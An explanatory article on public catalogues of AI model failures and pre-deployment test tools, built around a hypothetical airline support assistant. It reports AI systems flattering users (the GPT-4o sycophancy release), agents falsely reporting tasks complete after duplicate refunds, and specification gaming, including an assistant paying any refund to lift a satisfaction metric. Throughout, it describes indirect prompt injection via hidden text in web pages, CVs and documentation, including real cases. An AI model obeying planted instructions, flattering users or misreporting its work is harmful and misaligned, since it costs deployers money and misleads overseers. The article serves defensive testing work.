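# Catalogues of known AI model failures and the tools that test for them before deployment

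## Known model failures, catalogues and test suites

A catalogue of AI model failures is a maintained collection of the ways AI models, and the applications companies build on them, go wrong. An entry may describe a recurring kind of failure, a weakness an attacker could use, or a single event. A test suite is a set of inputs, with rules for grading the responses, that a developer runs against a model or application to check for these failures. Most of the models are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Most developers who use these models did not train them. They rent or download a model, add their own instructions, documents and software tools, and offer the result to customers, so much of what they know about its weaknesses comes from other people's experience.

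Developers sometimes call such a weakness a "sharp edge". In ordinary software, the phrase means a feature that is easy to misuse. Examples in *sharp-edges*, a code-review aid from the security firm Trail of Bits, include a one-time password check that accepts any code when the time limit is set to zero, and a settings file in which one wrong value leads to disaster without a warning. A programmer who knows about the problem can use such a component safely for years. For AI, a sharp edge is a known way in which a model that usually works fails a user who did not expect it. Users may not catch the failure, because after many correct answers they have little reason to check the next one.

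### An airline's support assistant

An airline might put a support assistant on its website. When a customer sends a message, a search program fetches the relevant pages of the airline's policy and passes them to a language model, along with the message and the airline's standing instructions. The model writes the reply and can also call a refund tool, which sends money back to the customer's card. Most conversations end well, but the assistant could invent a refund rule, follow instructions hidden in a retrieved page, refuse a harmless request, or issue a refund twice.

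A chatbot's wrong answer about refunds has cost one airline money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt spent $1,630.36 on two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its chatbot and ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no details of how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model, but a customer who relied on the answer would be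 in the same position either way.

Security specialists call the hidden-instruction failure indirect prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows the instruction. For the airline, the hidden text might be on a partner hotel's page that the search program fetches. The refund tool makes an attack more serious because, on David C's account, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool.

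A needless refusal does less harm and draws less attention than a dangerous reply. For example, an airline's assistant might refuse to discuss weapons when a passenger asks whether she may pack kitchen knives in her checked suitcase. She still has no answer, but an airline that tested only for dangerous replies would count the refusal as a success.

When an AI assistant sends a refund request and the connection times out before an answer arrives, it doesn't know whether the money has gone out, is about to go out, or will never go out. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often AI agents (models that act through software tools) get this wrong, in 25,930 simulated episodes involving charges, emails, posts and similar actions. When the first request had gone through and the agent could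 look that up, leading models instructed to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, the agents tried again, and 56% of episodes ended in a duplicate. The agent reported the task as complete in 90% of all episodes with a duplicate.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a public test for something close to this assistant. It gives a model a written policy for a shop or an airline, tools for acting on it, and a simulated customer played by another language model. It then compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state that a correct agent would have left. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models on the airline tasks and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules.

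### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A recurring way in which a model or an application does what its developer did not want | The assistant states refund rules that the policy does not contain |
| Incident | A single event in which a deployed system caused or nearly caused harm | One customer buys a ticket on the strength of an invented rule |
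| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone can exploit on purpose | Text on a fetched page can set off the refund tool |
| System under test | Whatever receives the test inputs, from a bare model to a whole application | The model with its instructions, policy search and refund tool |
| Probe | A piece of a test tool that sends inputs meant to bring out one failure mode | Fifty questions about refunds that the policy does not mention |
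| Grader | The component that decides whether a response is a failure | A program that compares each stated rule with the policy pages |
| Red teaming | Deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a system fail | Two employees spend a day trying to talk the assistant into a refund |

Writers use several of these words differently. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting form, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "flaw" as their broadest term, covering problems whether or not they involve malice or have caused harm so far. They define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that safety engineers tend to say "hazard" and security professionals "vulnerability". The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)'s *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* extends "vulnerability" to unintended failures such as demographic bias. The narrower sense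 in the table is useful in practice because a tester looking for vulnerabilities has to think like an attacker, whereas invented refund rules turn up in conversations with honest customers.

The system under test determines which failures can appear. For example, a model tested without tools cannot refund a customer twice.

### From an observed failure to a release decision

A failure has to go through several steps before it can affect a release. At the airline, a customer complains that the assistant promised money the policy excludes. An employee records the complaint with the question, the reply, the model version and the instructions in force, either in the company's own files or in a public catalogue. A tester then turns that conversation into many test cases, varying the wording and asking about missed connections and medical cancellations as well as funerals. A tool runs these cases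 against the assistant, and a grader marks the replies. Finally, someone compares the failure rate with a limit and decides whether the assistant goes live.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release in which the company had no test for a known type of failure. In April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's written principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the evaluations in the deployment process measured it. The existing tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.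 It began a full rollback three days after completing the rollout, then started adding sycophancy tests to the deployment process.

It is harder to know whether such a test would have stopped the release. At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, which may matter more than the extra test.

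The grading step can also fail. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set describes some of these errors. For example, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed the test.

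Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real use, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. They would set higher minimums for agents that act more independently. An assistant that gets nine cases in ten right may be useful if an employee reads each draft before it goes out, but unacceptable if it issues refunds alone.

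### The model from computer security

Much of this arrangement existed earlier in computer security. Public lists such as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) give each listed flaw in a software product its own number, so a software maker and its customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. Network scanners such as Nmap send small messages to the machines on a network and use the replies to identify what is running there. Metasploit is an open collection of exploits, working demonstrations of known flaws, which a security team can run against its own systems. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled a scanner for language models on Nmap, with prompts in place of network messages. They compared its collection of attacks, which outsiders can add to, with Metasploit's. For ordinary software, the routine often resolves the flaw: the list ties it to one version of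 a program, a scan finds that version on a server, and an administrator installs the patch.

### Where the comparison weakens

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' policies on vulnerability reports, leaves open whether AI vulnerabilities differ in kind from software flaws. Only 18% of the vendors explicitly addressed AI security in those policies. Testers do see one difference in practice, because an AI model can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

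Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They turned off random word choice wherever the provider allowed it, but outcomes still changed between runs, for reasons as small as the order in which a busy server does its arithmetic. They scored the consistency of each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and an even split would score 0. On the airline tasks, one agent in Princeton's results succeeded 78.5% of the time but had an average consistency of only 0.50. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, reports a similar gap for a recent model. On one group of 48 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47.9% of the tasks and in all three attempts on 29.2%.

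Small changes of wording can matter even more. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) puts models in the assistant's position after a timeout, but with software tasks instead of refunds. Each model had a valid idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The prompt also mentioned a second, useless key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the useless key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "candidate recovery key". Two sibling models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. Testing only the first wording would have largely missed Luna's problem.

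What counts as a failure also depends on the application. An assistant that promises refunds after travel is wrong at Air Canada but would be right at an airline with a more generous policy. Derczynski and colleagues write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". They reject using their scanner's results as a benchmark, since the same output can be harmful in one setting and unobjectionable in another. Software flaws can also depend on context (a public web page needs no password), but a CVE entry can usually describe a flaw without specifying who will run the program. *Building Trust* (2024) notes that a claim of model bias needs statistical evidence, whereas one demonstration may prove a software flaw, and that bias often falls outside the accepted definition of a security vulnerability. It proposes a separate numbered register for such flaws, alongside CVE.

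The two fields differ most in how fully flaws can be repaired. Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart whatever the user types. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the airline's instructions, the policy page and the customer's message as one run of text. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly, and advises limiting what the surrounding software allows. For the airline, that might mean a ceiling on refunds that the model cannot change. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identify 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and similarly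 judge many of them only partly patchable, because the weakness comes from the training data or the way the model learns, and there is no single faulty line of code to correct.

The double refund is an exception because it can mostly be fixed in one place outside the model. When Li let every action in the simulation accept an idempotency key, with no other change, the agents used the keys in 98% of episodes and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Li's simulated refund tool already ignored repeats, and an airline can build its own refund tool the same way, whatever model it uses.

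## What the main catalogues record

Suppose the airline's assistant obeys a sentence an attacker has hidden in a partner hotel's web page, and sends a refund to the attacker's card. This would appear in one public catalogue as a kind of risk, in another as an event, and in a third as an attack technique. Because the catalogues count different things, their sizes are hard to compare. For a developer who wants to test an assistant, the contents of an entry matter more than the size of the catalogue, because most entries contain nothing a tester could run.

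### Risks named in other lists

Researchers at MIT and several partner institutions maintain the AI Risk Repository, the broadest of these catalogues. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 1,725 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the growth since then came from three rounds of added frameworks, including a British government discussion paper and a study of 499 publicly reported incidents.

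*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) explains how the team built an earlier version of the catalogue, which covered 1,612 risks. They searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked the people who wrote them what else to include, and followed citations in both directions. They then copied each risk into a spreadsheet with a quotation and page number, and classified it based only on how the source presented it. An entry therefore shows that somebody has published a description of the risk, even if the risk has never caused harm. A risk that ten frameworks mention can appear ten times.

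The team sorts the entries in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each part has an "other" option for when the source is unclear. According to the sources, AI systems cause 41% of the risks in the 1,612-risk version and humans cause 39%, while 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it. The domain taxonomy sorts the same entries by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains include discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, and AI system safety, failures and limitations. In that version, the last of these held 26% of the risks.

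The hidden hotel instruction fits subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Its causal codes would be human, intentional and after deployment. An invented refund rule would go under 3.1, false or misleading information, with the codes AI, unintentional and after deployment. The double refund probably belongs in 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. A developer who filters the spreadsheet by these codes can quickly see what other people have worried about and find references.

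The percentages measure how often writers on AI risk bring up a subject. Subdomain 2.2 accounted for 7% of the risks and 3.1 for 3%, but that doesn't mean an airline is twice as likely to encounter hidden instructions as invented rules. The airline also couldn't test for many of the entries, such as competition between AI developers or the environmental harm from data centres. The merged list is still more useful than most of its sources, because the average framework mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains and none mentioned all of them.

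### Events that caused harm

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, records actual events. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its current editorial rules. A submission must describe a specific event, with an identifiable AI system and some harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source must support the account. The editors also apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record public allegations without trying to determine whether each one is true.

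In this database, a "report" is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and one numbered incident can have several reports. A later lawsuit over the same event adds a report without creating a new incident. Editors can also mark an incident as a "variant" of an earlier one if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced variants because some systems produce incidents in large numbers. They also proposed a separate tier, called "issues", because two years after its launch the database had a backlog of submissions that were informative about AI risk but described no harmful event.

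In mid-November 2026, the newest record on the database's front page was Incident 1828. This number only roughly indicates the total because editors sometimes merge duplicates. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incident numbers from May to July, and editors assigned about 210 more by mid-November. Atherton warns against treating these counts as rates of harm because they depend partly on which older stories the editors chose to research.

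Other counts of AI incidents differ widely. Slattery and colleagues credited the Incident Database with "over 3,000 real-world instances", well above its highest incident number even in late 2026, so they were probably counting reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that draws on a large collection of news articles. In early December 2026 it showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards (situations that could lead to harm but haven't yet). That total is more than ten times the Incident Database's, but much of the gap may come from what each counts.

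The airline's case would count as an incident if the assistant obeyed the hotel page, the refund went out, and a newspaper covered it. The editors would write a title and a description of about 500 characters, name the model's maker as developer and the airline as both deployer and harmed party, and attach the article. If a bank employee noticed the payment and stopped it, the case could still qualify as near harm, because someone outside the system prevented the loss. It usually would not qualify if the assistant's own refund limit blocked the payment, because a built-in safeguard had worked as designed.

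A tester who found the same weakness before launch would normally have nothing to submit as an incident, because Atherton and McGregor's rules by default exclude errors that stay inside testing and security demonstrations that harm nobody. That makes sense for a record of harm, but it means a company with good tests may not appear in the database. A test can still become an incident if it affects outsiders. Incident 1828 came from a safety evaluation in late October 2026, when AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

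Two records from Atherton's list resemble the airline's problem. In Incident 1497, someone reportedly hid a prompt in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate Galileu, an AI tool that the courts use. In Incident 1556, a user of the social network X reportedly got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens, with a request written in Morse code. Together, the two incidents give a developer good reason to test whether hidden text can cause a financial loss. They are less help in writing the test, because an incident record has no required field for the attacker's exact text, the model version or the system's instructions at the time. The attached reports may not include these details either.

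### Reports with reproducible details

The non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database. AVID aims to record reproducible details that the Incident Database lacks, down to particular models and datasets, and to cover unintended failures, which MITRE's attack catalogue leaves out. Its records are either reports, which each document one occurrence with supporting evidence, or vulnerabilities, which each describe a recurring failure mode.

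AVID's *Database* sorts reports into four types, in increasing order of quantitative evidence:

| Report type | AVID's standard | What the airline might submit |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative judgement from one sample or a handful | One conversation in which the assistant obeyed a hotel page |
| Advisory | A qualitative judgement from multiple incidents | An account of several such conversations, on different pages |
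| Measurement | A quantitative test, with its data and metric | A test of 200 altered pages, in which the assistant obeyed 14 |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | The same 7% result, judged against a limit of 1% |

A detection can use the same test as a measurement, but it also needs a limit, set in advance, on how much failure is acceptable. An airline might set that limit far lower for an assistant that can send money than for one that only answers questions.

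AVID's maintainers rebuilt the database in 2026. It originally covered all kinds of machine learning, but Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that it now concentrates on general-purpose systems, including downloadable models, commercial assistants, developers' tools and agents. The release added 277 reports but no vulnerability records, which the maintainers have paused because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Those records were meant to describe recurring failure modes, so for now developers have to infer the general problem from individual reports.

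Many of the new reports concern ordinary software. The first 58 with 2026 numbers all correspond to entries in the CVE list. One of them is an SQL injection flaw in LlamaIndex, a popular library for connecting models to documents. A developer can find a flaw like this by checking which version of the library the application uses, without sending the model any messages. These 58 are followed by dozens of reports on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and then by results from the scanner garak.

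The collection contains several reports similar to the hotel attack. Report AVID-2026-R0055 describes how a prompt injection in a malicious documentation page could make the agent in Cursor, a code editor, write files where it shouldn't. This is nearly the same failure as the airline's, except that the agent misuses a file tool instead of a refund tool. The collection also includes nine measurements from 20 February 2026, in which garak tested Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The probes in these tests hide instructions in material that the model has to work on, such as a report, a text for translation or a CV. The CV probe closely resembles the example of the recruiter's tool in David C's warning about prompt injection.

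AVID's *Taxonomy Library* offers two views of a record. The effect view, for auditors, sorts failures into security, ethics and performance. The lifecycle view, for developers, sorts them into six stages, from understanding the business problem to deployment. The hotel attack would be a security failure at deployment. Since the rebuild, users can also sort the same evidence by other schemes, including their own. Majumdar argues for allowing this because security teams think in severity scores and policy teams in regulatory categories, so any single scheme would suit some users badly.

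### Attack techniques

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues attackers' goals and methods in its ATLAS knowledge base. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A "tactic" is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. MITRE ATLAS (2026), the July release of the underlying data, has 16 tactics. Some, such as reconnaissance, come well before anyone sends the model a message. For example, an attacker might read a company's technical blog to learn which model it uses.

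Each ATLAS technique has an identifying number, a description, the kinds of system it applies to and a link to any matching entry in ATT&CK. Since September 2025 it also has a maturity rating, the closest ATLAS comes to a standard of evidence. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" techniques as those shown to work in research, "demonstrated" techniques as those that have worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" techniques as those that have worked in a real attack. A developer with little time might reasonably test for realized techniques first, but the rating does not measure how often a technique succeeds against a particular product.

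In September 2025 ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. Much of the new material concerns agents. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, later counted 170 techniques, apparently including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

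The hotel attack is technique AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS. MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* reproduces the definition, in which an adversary injects prompts through a separate channel that the model takes in, such as text from a website. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries, lists the technique as "demonstrated" and includes a case study from February 2026. Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make OpenClaw, an AI agent, run a malicious script without alerting its user. One listed mitigation is logging what goes through the model. A log would help the airline's staff find out afterwards which page had caused the refund, but it wouldn't stop the payment.

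ATLAS would record the attack on the airline only if someone submitted it as a case study. Its entry for the technique is useful for planning, because a security team can place the technique in a longer sequence of steps. The attacker prepares the hotel page (resource development, in ATLAS's terms), the assistant takes the hidden text as an instruction (execution), and the airline loses money (impact). The airline could stop the attack at any of these steps, but a test of the model alone would cover only the second.

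### Short ranked lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its ranking of web application flaws, publishes shorter lists, which developers are more likely to read than a catalogue of 170 techniques. Its Top 10 for language-model applications appeared in 2023, and the 2025 edition puts prompt injection first. In December 2025 OWASP added a Top 10 for agentic applications, in which a model plans and acts through tools. "Agent goal hijack" is first on that list. Each entry in both lists covers a broad class of weakness, with a description, example scenarios and advice on prevention.

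The hotel attack falls under both of these top entries. It also falls under "excessive agency" on the language-model list, which covers an assistant with more power than its job needs, and under the misuse of tools on the agentic list. An airline that followed up on prompt injection alone might only try to make the model ignore hidden text. If it also followed up on excessive agency, it would ask why the assistant can send a refund without anyone's approval, which may be easier to fix.

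OWASP's scenarios are closer to tests than most ATLAS descriptions are. In one scenario reproduced by myctrl.tools, a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and hidden instructions on the page make the model insert an image link that leaks the private conversation. A tester could build that page in an afternoon. But the scenario doesn't specify the page's text, the model's settings or the number of attempts, so two companies using it could run quite different tests.

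The ranking is a matter of judgement too. Volunteers from the security field choose and rank the entries, drawing on their experience and on public cases. They put prompt injection first because they consider it the most important problem across many applications, but a given airline's assistant may well fail more often in other ways, such as by inventing a baggage fee. Companies also publish schemes for their own areas of concern, such as Microsoft's taxonomy of failures in AI agents.

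### Systems that meet the wrong objective

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, began a public list of a different kind of failure, called specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. In the best-known example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to learn to win races. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

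By 2020 the list had around 60 examples, many of them from games and simulated robots. An entry typically gives the intended goal, the behaviour the system learned and a reference to the original account. Anyone can suggest a case, and the evidence required is a credible description of what the system did. Many entries come from published research, while others started as anecdotes from the people who ran the experiments.

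The hotel attack doesn't belong on this list because it was caused by an outsider's instruction, not by the airline's own objective. A similar failure would belong if the airline had trained its assistant to maximise the share of conversations that customers mark as "resolved". The assistant might learn to please customers by paying every refund they ask for, whatever the policy allows. The share would rise while the airline lost money, with no attacker involved. A test suite built only from ATLAS and the OWASP lists could easily miss this failure, because neither catalogue starts from the possibility that the developer set the wrong objective.

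### Entries that a developer can rerun

To repeat a failure, a tester needs at least the input, the system's version and settings, and a rule for recognising the failure. The catalogues differ greatly in how much of this they record.

| Catalogue and compiler | One entry is | Evidence needed | Size | Can a developer rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository (MIT and partners) | A risk that a published framework names | A quotation and page reference | 1,725 risks (March 2026) | No |
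| AI Incident Database (Responsible AI Collaborative) | An event with harm or near harm | At least one source that supports the event | Numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) | Rarely, and only if a source gives the input and settings |
| AVID (AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance) | One occurrence of a failure, with evidence | Anything from one sample to a measured rate | 277 reports new in the 2026 rebuild, plus older records | Often, if the report names a public tool and an available model |
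| MITRE ATLAS (MITRE) | A technique that attackers can use | At least a research demonstration | 112 techniques and sub-techniques (September 2025), 170 on a later count | Not from the entry alone |
| OWASP Top 10 lists (OWASP volunteers) | A broad class of weakness | The contributors' judgement | Two lists of ten | No, but the scenarios suggest tests |
| Specification gaming list (Victoria Krakovna) | A case of a system meeting the wrong objective | A credible account of the behaviour | About 60 cases (2020) | Sometimes, if the training set-up is public |

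ATLAS may move up this table. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that act out attacks on AI systems and let a tester choose which model to attack. One of the first scenarios is prompt injection against a company's chatbot. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for rehearsing attacks on computer networks. A developer could then use an ATLAS number to find a program that acts out an attack, as well as a description of it.

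For now, the airline's best starting point is one of AVID's garak reports. The report on the hidden CV instruction names the tool, the probe and the exact model, and garak is free to download. A developer could first repeat the test on the same Kimi model to check that the tool works as expected, then run it on the model behind the airline's assistant. When only a model's maker can run it, outsiders can no longer repeat the tests once the maker withdraws that version. This applies to AVID's several reports on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

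The AVID report covers a model on its own reading a CV, so even an exact rerun would not show the airline whether money would leave its account. A model that ignores the hidden line in a CV might still follow one on a hotel page, where the text could pass for part of the partner's refund terms. To find out, a tester would have to plant a sentence in a copy of the hotel page, ask the assistant an ordinary question that makes it fetch the page, and then check the refund tool's records as well as the reply.

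## How failures get into a catalogue and which are missed

If the airline plants that sentence and its assistant sends the refund, the result will reach a public catalogue only if an employee submits it. Companies rarely gain from publishing their own weaknesses, so most entries come instead from researchers who review the literature, journalists, testers who run scanners, professional red teams, and users who report failures. Each of these sources favours some kinds of failure, so a developer who picks test cases from a catalogue ends up with tests that have the same bias.

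### Failures that make the news

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five filters between a harm and a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, make a record that survives, and get the record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report.

A double refund could be missed at almost any of these steps. A customer who is refunded twice may not complain. An accountant who finds the extra payment months later may take it for an ordinary payment error, and an airline that traces it to the assistant has no reason to tell a newspaper. The Air Canada case became public because the passenger lost money, knew that a chatbot had given the wrong answer, and took the airline to a tribunal.

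Failures are more likely to pass these filters if they cause sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers who have the means to complain. In the same paper's example of a missed failure, a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No claimant can afford to bring a case, no journalist covers it, and the system goes out of use before anyone identifies the pattern.

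Slow harms are hard to record even where the press is attentive. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, which excludes damage that builds up over months. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion as examples of slow harms. Large English-speaking companies are also overrepresented, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies tell their investors.

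*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. If that's right, failures could rise even while the number of chatbot stories stays steady.

### Scanners and disclosures

Scanner results don't depend on journalists, but a scanner can only find a failure if somebody has written a probe for it. AVID has nine measurements of a Kimi model because garak has probes for hidden instructions and somebody chose to run them on that model. A model with no reports in AVID may be just as vulnerable. A scanner is unlikely to find an invented refund rule, because the probe would need a copy of the airline's policy.

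Users and outside researchers could fill some of these gaps by reporting failures, but Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that 36% of 264 vendors provided no channel for reports.

The CVE list of software flaws includes few failures of AI models. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a 2025 study of about 128,000 entries, classed 1.57% as relevant to AI. Two thirds of those were conventional flaws in the software around a model, and 0.52% of all entries involved attacks on the AI itself. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, largely approves of this. It argues that a model under attack is still working as designed, so any CVE should name the application that exposed it. NVIDIA has an interest in that rule, which would keep its own models off the list. Under the rule, a CVE for the hotel attack would name the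 airline's assistant, and other companies that use the same model might never realize that the entry is relevant to their own products.

### What developers write about their own models

Developers know their models better than journalists do, and many publish a model card, a page of documentation about the model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects the risks that developers describe on these cards and compares them with those in the MIT repository and the AI Incident Database.

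In July 2024 researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. They searched for headings about risks, limitations, misuse and similar subjects, and found relevant sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the template's request for risk details unchanged. Only 9,668 cards described any risks, with 37,401 mentions in total, and much of this text was identical from card to card. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections.

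OpenAI's GPT-4o then extracted each risk as a short phrase with a verb and an object, such as "generates confusion". Its output agreed with human annotations 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. Software removed near-duplicates, which left 3,588 risks. Two of the researchers read through each category and cut these to the 2,863 in the published catalogue.

For the comparison, GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and 869 incidents into the MIT repository's seven domains. It classified each item three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 developer risks, the results matched human labels 84% of the time. The repository's own team had already labelled the 967 risks it then held. The researchers counted all 37,401 of the developers' risk mentions, including copies, because the other two sources also contain repeats.

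| Domain | Developers' model cards | MIT repository | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety, failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

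(The 40% is what remains after subtracting the repository's other shares.)

Developers concentrate on problems they can observe while building and testing a model, such as poor results on texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Researchers give far more space to effects on society. Rao and colleagues defend this emphasis, arguing that such harms take longer to appear and the news is less likely to report them.

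Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of the incidents, more than any other kind of misuse. Rao and colleagues think researchers and developers both neglect these harms because they depend on what people choose to do with a model, which is hard for researchers to anticipate and even harder for developers. For example, one card for a text-to-video model lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". Fraudsters have used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The card's warning arguably covers that scam, but it also covers many other harms and doesn't explain how to prevent any of them.

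The evidence of a blind spot is much stronger for developers than for researchers, because the researchers' figure for misuse (17%) is not far below the incident database's (22%). The incident figures also come mostly from the press, which is more likely to report a deepfake scam than a wrong baggage fee. Copying distorts the developers' figures, since a risk section that thousands of people copied is counted thousands of times.

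An airline shouldn't set its priorities from the incident column alone, because that column may undercount security failures. Attacks on AI systems and security weaknesses in them make up 6% of the repository's risks but only 1% of the incidents. Such attacks may have been rare up to January 2025, when the incident data end, but companies can often keep them quiet.

The share of model cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, perhaps because many newer models are adapted from older ones and reuse their documentation.

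### Microsoft's list of agent failures

Microsoft's taxonomy of failures in AI agents shows how long a catalogue can take to catch up. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the first version, was published in April 2025 and lists 27 failure modes, 16 under security and 11 under safety. It draws on tests by Microsoft's red team of the company's own agents, reviews by other Microsoft teams, and interviews with outside developers. Bryan, Severi and colleagues tried to cover future systems as well as existing ones, and warned that the list was not exhaustive.

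Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced a second version of the taxonomy in June 2026, with seven new categories. Several involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

| New category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin or tool description from an outside supplier contains plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
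| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge doesn't check |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for an agent that operates the screen |
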